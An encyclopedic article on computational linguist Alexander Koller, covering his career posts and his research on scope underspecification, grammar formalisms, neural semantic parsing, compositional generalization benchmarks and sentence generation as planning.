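# Alexander Koller, computational linguist at Saarland University: career, research and views on language models

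## Education, posts and current role

Alexander Koller is Professor of Computational Linguistics at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Germany. He studies how computers can represent the meaning of a sentence in a form they can calculate with, and how they can convert sentences to that form and back. He began with exact, rule-based models, and since the late 2010s he has increasingly combined them with neural networks. Many readers outside the field know him for the "octopus paper", which he and the American linguist Emily Bender published in 2020, about whether a system can learn meaning from text alone.

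The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society, defines computational linguistics as the scientific study of language from a computational perspective. Syntax is how words combine into phrases and sentences, and semantics is what they mean. Parsing means automatically computing a sentence's structure, usually as a tree that shows which words belong together. In semantic parsing, the program produces a formal statement of the sentence's meaning. Generation is the reverse process of producing a sentence from the content to be expressed.

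In his doctoral thesis, *Constraint-Based And Graph-Based Resolution of Ambiguities in Natural Language* (2004), Koller used two sentences to show the difference between syntax and semantics. "Peter saw the man with the telescope" has two syntactic structures, because "with the telescope" can modify either "saw" or "the man". "Every linguist speaks two languages" has only one structure but two meanings. It can mean that all linguists speak the same two languages, such as English and German, or that each speaks two languages, which may differ from one linguist to the next. A program that computes only syntax will not detect this second ambiguity.

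### Diplom and doctorate in Saarbrücken

Koller completed his Diplom, then the usual German degree before a doctorate, at Saarland University in 1999. His thesis, *Constraint Languages for Semantic Underspecification*, compared two formal languages that can describe all the readings of an ambiguous sentence at once. He proved that, apart from a few extra constructs, the two can express the same things. He also studied dominance constraints, an important part of one of the languages, and proved that deciding whether such a constraint has any solution is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

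He submitted his doctoral thesis in computer science on 19 July 2004 and defended it on 18 November. In it he got around that obstacle by using a restricted class of constraints that graph algorithms solve quickly and that seems to cover what linguists need. One of his two advisors, Manfred Pinkal, ran the large computational linguistics group in which Koller worked and, according to Koller's acknowledgments, insisted on clarity and precision in everything Koller wrote. The other, Gert Smolka, took the basic facts of linguistic modelling much less for granted than the others did, and their discussions helped Koller clarify his own views. Smolka also made him write the chapter on how a grammar of English can produce the constraints.

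Koller wrote the thesis within CHORUS, a project of the university's Collaborative Research Centre 378, and said that nearly all its results came from group work. His main collaborator was Joachim Niehren, who had brought him into CHORUS seven years earlier, around 1997, when Koller was still working towards the Diplom. Their joint papers, which run to 2004, deal mostly with the logic of tree descriptions that the thesis builds on. Koller also credits Niehren with teaching him how to do research and write a paper. Markus Egg supplied the linguistic judgments. Kurt Mehlhorn, Sven Thiel and Ernst Althaus, at the Max Planck Institute across the campus, knew graph algorithms and solved problems that Koller brought to them half-finished. Michael Kohlhase, whom he visited three times in Pittsburgh, kept him from abandoning the chapter on world knowledge.

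In one acknowledgement, Koller thanks the psycholinguist Matthew Crocker for ridding him of his "intense dislike for statistical methods", a dislike that seems odd given his later career.

Three colleagues from the CHORUS years kept working with Koller long afterwards, according to Saarland University's *Publications*. He and Stefan Thater wrote papers together from 2003 to 2010, many of them on software that solves the constraints and discards redundant readings. Marco Kuhlmann studied grammar formalisms, the mathematical systems in which linguists write grammar rules, and in particular how much each can express. He and Koller published together until 2015, several times with Giorgio Satta. Kristina Striegnitz worked with Koller on language generation. Around 2001 they and Malte Gabsdil built a text adventure game on top of a logical inference system, and from 2007 she helped set up the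 GIVE challenges, in which competing programs guided people through virtual worlds.

### Columbia, Edinburgh and a first return

Koller then held two postdoctoral posts, first at Columbia University in New York and then at the University of Edinburgh, going by the order on his homepage. Neither the homepage nor *Alexander Koller*, his profile at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, gives dates for them. He must have held both between his defence in November 2004 and the start of his next post in 2008.

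In those years Koller published with new co-authors and on a partly new subject. In 2007 he and Matthew Stone treated sentence generation as a planning problem, a search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. A year later he and Ronald Petrick reported their experiences with planning programs on this task, and won a best paper award at a planning workshop. He also continued his earlier work, relating different formalisms built on dominance to one another in a 2007 paper with Owen Rambow.

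From 2008 to 2011, before he took up his present chair, Koller was back in Saarbrücken leading a research group called "Efficient Algorithms in Computational Linguistics", according to the list of former groups in MMCI's *Cluster of Excellence on Multimodal Computing and Interaction*. The short biography on his homepage omits this post. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of university research, had established the cluster in 2007. The cluster spent most of its money on independent groups led by young researchers, eventually funding 43 of them.

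When he returned, he already knew Pinkal, the cluster's vice-speaker, and Mehlhorn, one of its principal investigators. Vera Demberg and Ivan Titov started their own groups in the cluster while his was running, and both have since written papers with him. He first worked with Demberg on a parser that models how people process a sentence word by word, and in recent years he has worked with Titov on how neural networks can handle sentence structures absent from their training data. In 2010 Koller also published his first paper with Jörg Hoffmann, who brought expertise in automated planning. Their next joint paper came in 2020. Since then they have worked on instructions for players of the computer game Minecraft and then on planning with large language models (LLMs), most recently in 2026.

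### Potsdam

In February 2010, Boethke (2010), in *Jobs*, advertised a full professorship in Theoretical Computational Linguistics at the University of Potsdam. Koller got the chair, but his start date is uncertain. He most likely started in 2011, when his Saarbrücken group ended and he and Konstantina Garoufi published a description of "the Potsdam NLG systems" (NLG is natural language generation). He was certainly there by July 2012, when Garoufi (2012), in *Post-doctoral researcher, University of Potsdam*, advertised for a new member of his group. Koller (2014) was still recruiting for Potsdam in December 2014, in a posting with the same title.

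Jonas Groschwitz began his doctoral work with Koller in the Potsdam group. Their joint papers, from 2015 to 2024, are about translating sentences into graphs that represent their meaning. Groschwitz first worked on this with tree automata, a classical tool of theoretical computer science, and later combined them with neural networks. Several of the parsers in Koller's later work come from this research.

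### The Saarland chair

In July 2016, before his second return to Saarland University, Koller advertised two positions in a new group there from his Potsdam address, to start in October if possible (Koller 2016, *Jobs*). According to Saarland University's *What's New at the Institute?*, he received his certificate of appointment on 18 August. The doctoral students Martín Villalba and Nikos Engonopoulos and the postdoc Christoph Teichmann moved with him from Potsdam. Groschwitz rejoined in October 2017, after a year at Macquarie University in Sydney.

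Lucia Donatelli became a regular co-author of Koller's in 2019. She had already worked with Abstract Meaning Representation, a widely used notation for writing the meaning of a sentence as a graph, and had applied it to dialogue between people and robots. She and Koller worked on parsers for such graphs and on cooking recipes, and in 2023 they published a survey of compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Michael Hahn, a professor in the same department, has been a co-author since 2025. His papers with Koller are about what transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can and cannot learn to compute, for instance whether they can chain several facts together or verify that a plan works.

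Koller has spent two sabbaticals at research laboratories. One was at Meta AI in Paris, for which he gives no date, and the other was at the non-profit Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2) in Seattle, which he announced in March 2023 as a six-month stay. He then published papers with AI2 researchers. In 2023 he wrote with Yejin Choi and others on whether language models recognise ambiguity, which he had studied with entirely different tools in his Diplom thesis. A 2024 paper with Peter Clark and others was on having a model break a task into smaller ones as needed.

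His main post is a professorship in the Department of Language Science and Technology, where he heads the Computational Linguistics group, one of ten research groups. He also holds a courtesy professorship in computer science and belongs to the associate faculty of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. Since October 2022 he has been a faculty member of the Saarbrücken unit of ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers. According to Saarland University's staff list, his group has twelve doctoral students and postdocs besides Koller, including an associated postdoc and a student he co-advises with the Max Planck Institute. Five of the twelve have topics that pair large language models with reasoning, tool use, logic, planning or reinforcement learning. Others work on dialogue, storytelling or adapting texts. The group also maintains DialogOS, a system for building spoken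 dialogue programs, and has developed Alto, a parser that handles many grammar formalisms with one set of algorithms.

### The research training group

Koller is also the speaker, or spokesperson, of the Research Training Group *Neuroexplicit models of language, vision, and action*. A Research Training Group is a type of DFG programme in which a university trains doctoral students on a common research theme. The group's name is given here as it officially appears in the DFG's record, and Koller's homepage uses the same wording. His Max Planck profile has "Reasoning" instead of "Action", which is probably a slip.

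A neuroexplicit model combines neural and explicit parts. The neural parts learn their task from data, while the explicit parts hold knowledge in a form that a human expert can read and write, such as grammar rules or a description of what each action in a plan does. The better-known term "neurosymbolic" covers only models whose explicit part consists of symbols, as in logic. "Neuroexplicit" also covers, for example, a computer vision system that uses differential equations for the physics of a scene.

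The researchers acknowledge that neural models are far more accurate than purely explicit ones and can handle much larger problems. They argue that adding explicit parts could help a model apply what it has learned to related tasks, cope with small changes to its input, and give answers that people can explain. In Saarland Informatics Campus' *Research training group in Saarbrücken treads new paths in Artificial Intelligence*, Koller gives the example of a self-driving car. Engineers would give it the traffic rules and formulas, such as the one for the longer braking distance on a wet road, before training it on data. Since it would not have to learn these from the data, it should need fewer examples, and people should find it easier to work out what knowledge it contains.

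Good neuroexplicit models are hard to design. Researchers currently have to develop one from scratch for each new task, with a lot of trial and error, and nobody understands the general principles well. The group's second aim, besides building the models, is to find such principles. In November 2025, RTG Neuroexplicit Models' *Introducing the Neuroexplicit Models Blog* added a motive from the spread of generative AI: the safety mechanisms of current models often come without any guarantee, so malicious users can get around them, and new regulations increasingly require interpretable predictions.

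The DFG approved the group in May 2023 and is funding it with about 7.5 million euros from 2023 to 2028. It could extend the funding, since it can support such groups for up to nine years. The group can have up to 24 doctoral students at a time under 13 principal investigators, including Hoffmann and Demberg. Demberg and Bernt Schiele of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics are vice speakers. According to the group's *About the RTG "Neuroexplicit Models"*, six students were to start in October 2023, six in September 2024 and twelve in September 2025. Each student has four years of funding and two advisors, often from different fields, and all take a course called "Ethics for Nerds". The partners are the two Max Planck Institutes on the campus (for Informatics and for Software Systems), the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information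 Security.

### Fellow of the ACL

On 10 December 2025 the ACL announced that it had elected Koller a Fellow, a distinction it has awarded since 2011 to members with extraordinary contributions to the field. A candidate needs a nomination from a current member and two further recommendations. The citation in ACL (2025) is for "foundational contributions to computational semantics, grammar formalisms, and neurosymbolic architectures." It does not mention the well-known octopus paper. According to Saarland University's *Alexander Koller elected ACL Fellow!* (2025), Koller was the only one of that year's eleven Fellows working in Europe. Peter Clark, his co-author from AI2, was also among the eleven.

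## Ambiguity, grammar formalisms and semantic parsing

### Underspecification and dominance constraints

Koller wrote his doctoral thesis on computational semantics, the first field in the ACL's citation. The thesis deals with scope ambiguity, which arises in sentences like "Every linguist speaks two languages" because quantifiers such as "every" and "two" can be interpreted in different orders.

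A program that lists every meaning, or reading, of a sentence would have to list 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for a sentence with ten independent two-way ambiguities. Koller gives the example "But that would give us all day Tuesday to be there." Even with its syntax fixed, the English Resource Grammar, a large hand-written grammar, assigns it 64,764 readings because of scope ambiguity. Most of these are equivalent, and people do not notice any ambiguity. Scope ambiguity is also common. Koller informally counted it in about a third of the first few hundred sentences of a German corpus, including cases with adverbs such as "sometimes".

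With underspecification, a program computes one compact description that covers all the readings, instead of listing them, and extracts individual readings only when it needs them. Koller's descriptions are dominance constraints, which are logical formulas about trees. They suit the task because a formula for a sentence's meaning is a tree, with its main operator at the top.

"Every linguist speaks two languages" has these two readings:

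- ∀x (linguist(x) → ∃₂y (language(y) ∧ speak(x, y)))
- ∃₂y (language(y) ∧ ∀x (linguist(x) → speak(x, y)))

Here ∀x means "for every x", ∃₂y "there are two y", → "if … then" and ∧ "and". Each linguist can have a different pair of languages when ∀x is on the outside, but all linguists share one pair when ∃₂y is.

Both formulas consist of the same three fragments, where □ marks a hole that another fragment has to fill:

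- ∀x (linguist(x) → □), from "every linguist"
- ∃₂y (language(y) ∧ □), from "two languages"
- speak(x, y), from the verb

One node of a tree dominates another if it lies anywhere above it on the path from the root. The constraint for this sentence requires the holes of both quantifier fragments to dominate speak(x, y), but it does not specify the order of the quantifiers. Branches of a tree never rejoin, so both fragments must lie on the same path to the verb, one above the other. Only two trees built from these fragments satisfy the constraint, and they are the sentence's two readings. Further links record which quantifier binds each variable.

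Since no known method solves every dominance constraint quickly, Koller and his colleagues turned to "normal" dominance constraints, which can be drawn as graphs of fragments joined by dominance edges. They proved that such a graph has a solution exactly when it contains no "hypernormal cycle", a closed loop that may follow edges in either direction but never uses two dominance edges from the same hole.

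A small example shows why such a loop makes a constraint unsolvable. Suppose fragments A and B have two holes each, C must lie below the first hole of both, and D below the second hole of both. Since A and B both lie above C, one must be above the other. If A is above B, then C and D, which are below B, must lie below the same hole of A as B does. But the constraint puts them below different holes of A. The same contradiction arises if B is above A, so no tree satisfies the constraint.

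An algorithm can search for these loops in quadratic time, so doubling the size of the graph at most roughly quadruples the work. A program can use the same test to enumerate readings efficiently, because it can recognise a dead end before exploring it. Koller presented the result as the first provably polynomial solver for any formalism of scope underspecification. The guarantee covers only the time for each reading, since a sentence can still have exponentially many readings.

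The solutions of a dominance constraint do not always correspond to readings of the sentence, because some constraints are satisfied only by trees that contain material not from the sentence. Koller proved that this never happens if the constraint's graph meets a further condition on how its fragments connect, and that every constraint from the English grammar in his thesis meets this condition. He believed, but did not prove, that all constraints needed for semantics meet it too. He and Stefan Thater also proved that, under this condition, dominance constraints are equivalent to Hole Semantics, another underspecification formalism, so researchers could use grammars and solvers written for one with the other.

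Context often settles which reading a speaker meant. If the next sentence begins "These two languages are English and German", each linguist can no longer have a separate pair. Koller showed how to add such information to the constraint, which in some cases removes every unwanted reading without listing any. World knowledge was harder to use. He used a theorem prover to detect when all readings contradict known facts by checking only some of the readings, but logical contradiction did not always match people's intuitions about which readings are impossible. He left out preferences, such as people's tendency to choose the more usual of two readings.

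### Interpreted regular tree grammars and Alto

The link with Hole Semantics allowed two formalisms to share software. In 2011 Koller and Marco Kuhlmann applied the same idea to grammars on a much larger scale. Linguists had developed many grammar formalisms, each typically with its own parsing algorithm. Koller and Kuhlmann's interpreted regular tree grammars (IRTGs) separate the rules of a grammar from the objects they build.

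The rules generate only derivation trees, which record which rule applied where. Each rule also has one or more interpretations, which are instructions for building a string, a graph or some other object. A grammar for "Emma slept" needs three rules:

| Rule | String interpretation | Graph interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence → r1(noun phrase, verb phrase) | Join the two strings in order | Put the noun phrase's node into the verb's agent slot |
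| Noun phrase → r2 | "Emma" | A node labelled "Emma" |
| Verb phrase → r3 | "slept" | A node labelled "sleep" with an empty agent slot |

The grammar generates the derivation tree r1(r2, r3). Its string value is "Emma slept", and its graph value is a "sleep" node with an "agent" edge to an "Emma" node.

Parsing runs this process backwards:

1. The parser works out every way to assemble the input string from smaller strings. It stores them compactly in a tree automaton, a finite set of rules that accepts some trees and rejects others.
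2. Using the string interpretation in reverse, it converts this automaton into one that accepts every derivation tree with the input as its string value.
3. It intersects the result with the grammar, which leaves only the derivation trees that the grammar allows.
4. It evaluates these trees in the graph interpretation to obtain the possible meanings.

Only the first step depends on the kind of object. To generate a sentence from a graph, the program first finds the ways to assemble the graph and reads off strings at the end. Adding a second string interpretation, for German, lets the same procedure translate. To add a formalism, a researcher has to define its objects and the operations that combine them, and can reuse the rest. As with underspecification, the parser keeps all analyses in one compact structure and lists them only if necessary.

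A general algorithm is faster for some formalisms than for others, and there can be far more ways to take apart a graph than a string. Several later papers in Saarland University's list address speed, including work on parsing graphs in 2015, efficient techniques for tree automata in 2016 and coarse-to-fine parsing in 2017. Johannes Gontrum, Jonas Groschwitz, Koller and Christoph Teichmann also published a paper in 2017 on Alto, the group's software for these grammars. That same year, Meaghan Fowlie and Koller used IRTGs to parse minimalist grammars, a formal version of Noam Chomsky's later theory of syntax.

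### The AM parser

A hand-written grammar covers only the constructions its writers foresaw. For ordinary text, Koller's group instead trained parsers on graphbanks, collections of sentences that annotators or existing grammars have paired with meaning graphs. From 2017 on, Groschwitz, Koller and their colleagues developed the apply-modify (AM) algebra, a small set of operations for building such graphs, and a neural parser that uses it.

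*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AM parser predicts a meaning graph indirectly. One neural network scores possible graph fragments for each word. Another uses the representations of two words to score the possible operations between them. The parser looks for a high-scoring combination in which the operations form a tree over the words, and fixed rules then turn this tree into a graph.

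In "The boy wants to sleep soundly", the fragment for "wants" has two empty slots, one for the wanter and one for what is wanted. The fragment for "sleep" has one, for the sleeper. The Modify operation attaches "soundly" to "sleep" and leaves the sleeper slot open. The Apply operation fills a slot, here by inserting "sleep" into "wants". The sleeper slot and the wanter slot have the same name, so they merge, and a second Apply puts "boy" into the merged slot. The finished graph shows that the boy is both the wanter and the sleeper, although the sentence mentions him only once.

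Every fragment has a type, which lists its empty slots and what each accepts. In this sentence, the slot for what the boy wants accepts only a graph that still lacks its own subject. The parser can therefore put "sleep" there but not "boy", however high the network scores the edge to "boy". A modifier may not introduce new empty slots, and a complete graph may not have any left.

According to Weißenhorn and colleagues, the 2019 version by Matthias Lindemann, Groschwitz and Koller was the first semantic parser with high accuracy on all the major graphbanks. Most earlier systems handled only one graphbank. In 2020 the same three researchers published much faster parsing algorithms that guarantee correct types. The lead in accuracy did not last, and in 2021 other researchers set a new record on Abstract Meaning Representation with a lightly modified BART, a pretrained sequence-to-sequence model.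 Such models convert a sequence of words into another sequence, with no built-in grammar or types.

### COGS and structural generalization

If a plain neural network can outperform a parser with built-in structure, building in structure needs another justification. Koller's group looked for one in compositional generalization, the ability to interpret new sentences by recombining parts seen in training.

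Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, had built a test for this from artificial English sentences paired with logical formulas. The training data leave out certain combinations, and the test data contain 21 types of them. Eighteen types are lexical, meaning that a known word appears in a known structure for the first time. For example, "hedgehog" is always a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and an object in the test ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). In the other three types the structure itself is new:

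- **Object to subject:** in training, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"). In the test they modify subjects ("The cake on the table burned").
- **Phrase recursion:** training sentences nest such phrases at most two deep ("a ball in a bowl on the table"), and test sentences three to twelve deep.
- **Clause recursion:** the same depths apply to clauses such as "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced".

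Kim and Linzen's models were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of sentences, but reached at most 35% on the new combinations. Other researchers soon raised this above 80%. Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, broke the scores down by type and showed that the averages hid an almost complete failure on new structures. They compared two pretrained sequence-to-sequence models, BART and T5, with the AM parser and LeAR, another group's parser that also builds meanings from parts.

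| Model (accuracy in %) | Object to subject | Phrase recursion | Clause recursion | 18 lexical types | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0 | 12 | 0 | 91 | 79 |
| T5 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 97 | 83 |
| AM parser | 78 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| LeAR | 93 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 |

To get these scores, Weißenhorn and colleagues had to train the AM parser on a larger version of the data, with 100 examples of each critical word instead of one. With the original data, its overall score was about 78%, mainly because it inserted wrong words into correct structures. They also had to give it the distances between words. Without these, its score on phrase recursion was only 41%, because it had not learned that in COGS each phrase always modifies the noun just before it.

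The object-to-subject sentences are no longer than those in training, so length does not explain why BART and T5 fail on them. The difficulty of semantics does not explain it either, because the models failed in the same way when Yao and Koller replaced the formulas with syntax trees, and then with a list of each word's part of speech. On the part-of-speech version, both models scored 0% on object-to-subject sentences, while a program that gave every word its most frequent label in the training data scored 92%.

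A small classifier could recover a sentence's syntax from the output of BART's encoder, the half that reads the input. But the decoder, which writes the output, failed to use this information for new structures. Even when the researchers supplied the correct syntax tree as input, BART scored 0% on object-to-subject sentences and 8% or less on both kinds of recursion. It tended to repeat familiar patterns. For example, given "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", it produced a formula in which the baby screams the tray.

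### SLOG

COGS has only three structural types, a narrow basis for a claim about a whole class of models. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli, Koller and colleagues, 2023) extended it to 17, using Alto to generate the sentences. It added relative clauses, questions and centre embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another ("the cat that the dog that … chased held"). A Transformer trained from scratch reached 27.1% accuracy, T5 40.6% and the first version of Meta's LLaMA 40.1%. The AM parser reached 70.8%.

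The training data had up to four levels of nesting, and some test sentences had twelve. The Transformers scored 0% whenever the correct formula was longer than any they had seen in training. With shorter formulas, LLaMA still got only 46% of the more deeply nested phrases right, 40% of the clauses and none of the centre embeddings. The AM parser got all of these right.

However, it failed on every question like "What did Ava say that the cat saw?", because the version that Li and colleagues used cannot build the trees with crossing edges that these questions require. On some other questions, its accuracy ranged from 0 to 80%, depending on the random starting point of training.

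### Whether better training closes the gap

In *Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization* (Yao and Koller, 2024), T5 had to produce simpler formulas, without variables. It scored 88.2% on object-to-subject sentences, so the zero reported in 2022 had much to do with notation. Recursion remained hard, with scores of 24.1% for phrases and 32.3% for clauses.

They then generated extra training data by sampling formulas at random from a grammar and having a second T5 model write a sentence for each. This raised accuracy on phrase recursion to 87.8% and on clause recursion to 50.7%, although only 0.2% of the test formulas appeared in the extended data. The method requires a grammar of the formulas, which is usually easy to write because the formulas belong to a formal language.

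The strongest objection to the 2022 paper came in September 2026. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo argue that new structures are hard because COGS has so few kinds of structure, not because Transformers are bad at them. The training data contain about 400 nouns but only three ways to build a noun phrase, so a model gets very little evidence that noun phrases are interchangeable, though it gets plenty for nouns.

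To test this, they added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, but never the kind used in the test. Small Transformers initially scored 1.7% on object-to-subject sentences. Adding participles ("a dog eating a bone"), adjectives and relative clauses raised the score to 55.4%, and plurals raised it to 69.3%. New verb tenses, which do not make noun phrases more varied, added little, as the researchers had predicted. Two invented constructions raised the score to 92.4%. Adding more data of the original kind had no effect. In a simpler artificial language, where they could give words and structures about equal variety, new structures were no harder to learn than new words.

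This is good evidence that variety in training matters more than Yao and Koller's title suggests, but it covers only one of the three structural types in COGS. Moisio and colleagues left out both kinds of recursion because the test formulas contain variable names that never occur in training, which makes the task practically impossible for these models. The 2024 scores show that recursion remains difficult for T5 even without variables.

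*Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) instead presents a program written by hand in a language that models what Transformers can compute. The program handles modified subjects by ignoring the modifying phrase until it has to output it. A Transformer could in principle use this method too, so the obstacle may lie in what it learns from the data.

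Larger pretrained models are harder to judge. Moisio and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which pretrained models had no trouble with object-to-subject sentences, but such sentences are ordinary English, and the models had presumably read many of them before the test. Li and colleagues had warned of this problem and suggested deep centre embedding as a fairer test because it is very rare in real text. In *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024), Lindemann, Koller and Titov first trained T5 to change sentence structure, which improved its score on deep centre embedding by 8 to 14 percentage points, depending on the version.

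The 2026 results on SLOG come from parsers that combine a neural network with explicit structure. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, April 2026), also from Saarland University, reports 67.3% for a system that learns how to combine words, although its training targets still come from a hand-designed set of grammatical types. The system got 11 of SLOG's 17 generalization types completely right. In the two partly correct types that Wei broke down further, it got each pattern either always right or always wrong.

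*On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, July 2026) replaces the AM algebra with types that specify whether a word combines to its left or its right. With the same language encoder, the new parser scored higher than the AM parser, at 75.9%, but the difference is within the variation between training runs. The new parser did much better when a phrase moved to a new position and much worse on recursion. A larger encoder raised its score to 90.7%, but Wei did not try that encoder with the AM parser. To compare the parser with language models, Wei reused the 2023 scores of T5 and LLaMA. These are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the results do not show how today's models compare with such parsers.

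*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) defines structural generalization as applying a finite set of rules correctly to any new combination. A finite test can show that a system lacks this ability, but it cannot prove that the system has it. The author believes that structural generalization is hard for purely neural networks, and wants to prove it.

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, a 2023 study by Koller, Yejin Choi and colleagues, tested how well language models could explain the different meanings of ambiguous sentences. Human judges accepted only 32% of the explanations from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, compared with 90% of those in the researchers' dataset.

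## Language generation and dialogue in shared settings

Besides parsing, Koller has worked on language generation, especially situated generation, in which a program produces language for a listener in a physical or virtual setting that the program can observe. The program often has to produce a referring expression, a phrase such as "the blue button on the left" that should let the listener identify one object.

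Byron, Koller and colleagues (2009) point out in *Report on the First NLG Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments* that classical research on referring expressions dealt with single noun phrases in a world that does not change. The task is quite different when the listener can walk around. "The green button in front of you" works only once the listener is facing the button, so the program has to predict what the listener will see. If it takes too long, the listener may have turned away and the instruction will be wrong. But movement can also help. People giving instructions sometimes first send the listener to a spot where a simpler description will do.

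The listener can also misunderstand, and the program has to infer this from what the listener does. In *Experiences with Planning for Natural Language Generation*, Koller and Petrick give the example of a listener told to "turn around and walk through the door". If the listener takes a roundabout route to the door, the program should not interrupt. If a listener told to walk to the centre of the room leaves it or stands still, the program should treat the instruction as having failed.

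### Sentence generation as planning

In automated planning, each action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and effects, which change the state. In *Sentence generation as a planning problem*, Koller and Stone (2007) treated adding a word to a sentence as such an action. They used a tree-adjoining grammar, which gives every word a small piece of syntax tree. The piece for "likes" has gaps for two noun phrases, while the program can insert the piece for "white" into an existing noun phrase.

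In their main example, the speaker wants to convey that Mary likes a certain rabbit. The hearer knows Mary and two rabbits, and the speaker means the white one. The program keeps track of distractors, the individuals that the hearer could still mistake for the intended one. A planner can find these five steps:

| Word added | Main preconditions | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| likes | A sentence is missing, and the speaker knows that Mary likes this rabbit | Expresses that fact, opens gaps for the liker and the liked, and makes Mary and the other rabbit distractors for the liked |
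| Mary | A noun phrase is missing for someone called Mary | Fills the first gap and rules out everyone with another name |
| rabbit | A noun phrase is missing for a rabbit | Fills the second gap, rules out Mary and creates the need for an article |
| the | The hearer already knows of the rabbit | Supplies the article |
| white | The rabbit is white | Rules out the other rabbit |

After four steps the program has a grammatical sentence, "Mary likes the rabbit", but it has not reached its goal because the other rabbit is still a distractor. To meet the goal, the sentence must have no missing phrases or articles, express everything intended, and leave no distractors. Once the plan is finished, the program reconstructs the syntax tree from it and reads off the words in order. If the hearer did not already know of the rabbit, there would be no distractors and "the" would be unavailable, so the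 planner would produce "Mary likes a rabbit".

Most generation systems planned the content of a sentence, including its referring expressions, in one step and put it into words in another. Koller and Stone's program does both at once, so it can shorten a description when the rest of the sentence helps identify what is being described. For example, "likes" needs an animate subject, so the description of the subject does not have to rule out inanimate objects. The program cannot use every clue of this kind. If there are several rabbits and several hats but only one rabbit in a hat, "X takes the rabbit from the hat" is clear enough, but the program would still try to describe the rabbit and the hat so that each description was unique on its own.

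### How fast the planners were

Koller and Stone wrote their problems in PDDL, the standard input language for planners, so that they could use existing software. The problem is NP-complete, but FF, a planner that Jörg Hoffmann had helped develop, took under 100 milliseconds for the rabbit sentence and 890 milliseconds when the rabbit needed six adjectives. It spent only about a tenth of its time searching for a plan and the rest on grounding, which means listing in advance every combination of an action with the individuals it could involve.

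When Koller and Petrick increased the number of rabbits from one to ten but still needed only one adjective, FF's time rose from 60 milliseconds to 2.4 seconds, although the plan did not get longer. Their own simple planner, which worked out combinations only as it came across them, went from 30 to 50 milliseconds, but its time grew much faster than FF's as the sentences got longer.

Koller and Hoffmann (2010) then found, in *Waking Up a Sleeping Rabbit*, that some of the obstacles were trivial. They switched off a check in FF's preprocessing that achieved nothing in this task and fixed a fault that made FF build an enormous table it did not need. These repairs alone made FF at least 1,000 times faster in a test with a large English grammar, and it could generate a 24-word sentence in under two seconds. They found it "slightly unsettling" that such small faults could hold up an application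 for years unless its users knew the planner's developer.

They also changed how FF searched. The original version divided its goals into stages. It first searched for any complete sentence and only then took the intended meaning into account, by which time it was often stuck with the wrong sentence. With staging switched off and a different search strategy, FF generated a 29-word sentence with two adjectives in each noun phrase in about 14 seconds, compared with 3.5 minutes for its usual strategy.

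One remaining difficulty was that FF chooses its next action by estimating how many more it will need, and this estimate can be too low. For "The white rabbit sleeps", it estimates at the start that "sleeps" alone will be enough, because the other rabbit becomes a distractor only after "sleeps" has created a gap for a subject. With many rabbits, the estimate can be far too low. No version of the planner managed more than four clauses joined by "and", even without adjectives. Koller and Hoffmann were right that planning had become practical for this task, but only for sentences of moderate size.

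### The GIVE challenges

In the GIVE challenges (Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments), research teams entered programs that guided people through a treasure hunt in a virtual 3D world. Players had to press a button to move a picture hiding a wall safe, press other buttons in the right order to open the safe, and take the trophy inside. Some buttons did nothing or set off an alarm, and players lost if they stepped on an alarmed floor tile. Chairs, plants and lamps served as landmarks.

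The program had a complete map and a plan for solving the hunt, and it sent written instructions as the player moved. The player could not reply. The shortest plan for one sample world had 108 steps, most of them single moves, so giving the instructions step by step would have been tedious. A good program had to merge many steps into one instruction and sometimes split one step into several.

Evaluating such programs had been expensive, because each team had to bring people into a laboratory. For GIVE, the organisers recruited players over the internet and connected each one to a randomly chosen program and one of three worlds. They recorded whether players succeeded, how long they took and how many instructions they received, and asked them to rate the program afterwards.

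| | GIVE-1 (2008–09) | GIVE-2 (2009–10) | GIVE-2.5 (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Valid games | 1,143 | 1,825 | 536 by 29 August |
| Movement | Fixed steps and quarter turns | Free | Free |
| Success rate, worst to best program | 18–73% | 3–47% | 32–70% |

In the first challenge, a baseline from the University of Texas at Austin gave one step of the plan at a time. Only 40% of its players succeeded, but those who did took 129 seconds on average, less than with any other program. The programs from Union College and Madrid reached 73% and 71%, with average times of about 175 seconds. A playful entry that told players only whether they were getting "warmer" or "colder" scored lowest. The organisers had included it to check that their method could detect an obviously poor strategy. Some programs did much worse in one world, a single room full of objects and buttons, where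 a program might have to describe a blue button by its position beside another blue button. The programs from Union and Madrid did about equally well in every world.

In *Validating the web-based evaluation of NLG systems*, Koller, Striegnitz and colleagues (2009) checked whether results from anonymous internet users could be trusted. They repeated the easiest world in a laboratory with 91 people from a college campus and compared the five programs in pairs on 17 measures, for 170 possible differences. Of these, 26 were statistically significant only in the web experiment and six only in the laboratory. Whenever both experiments found a difference, they ranked the two programs in the same order.

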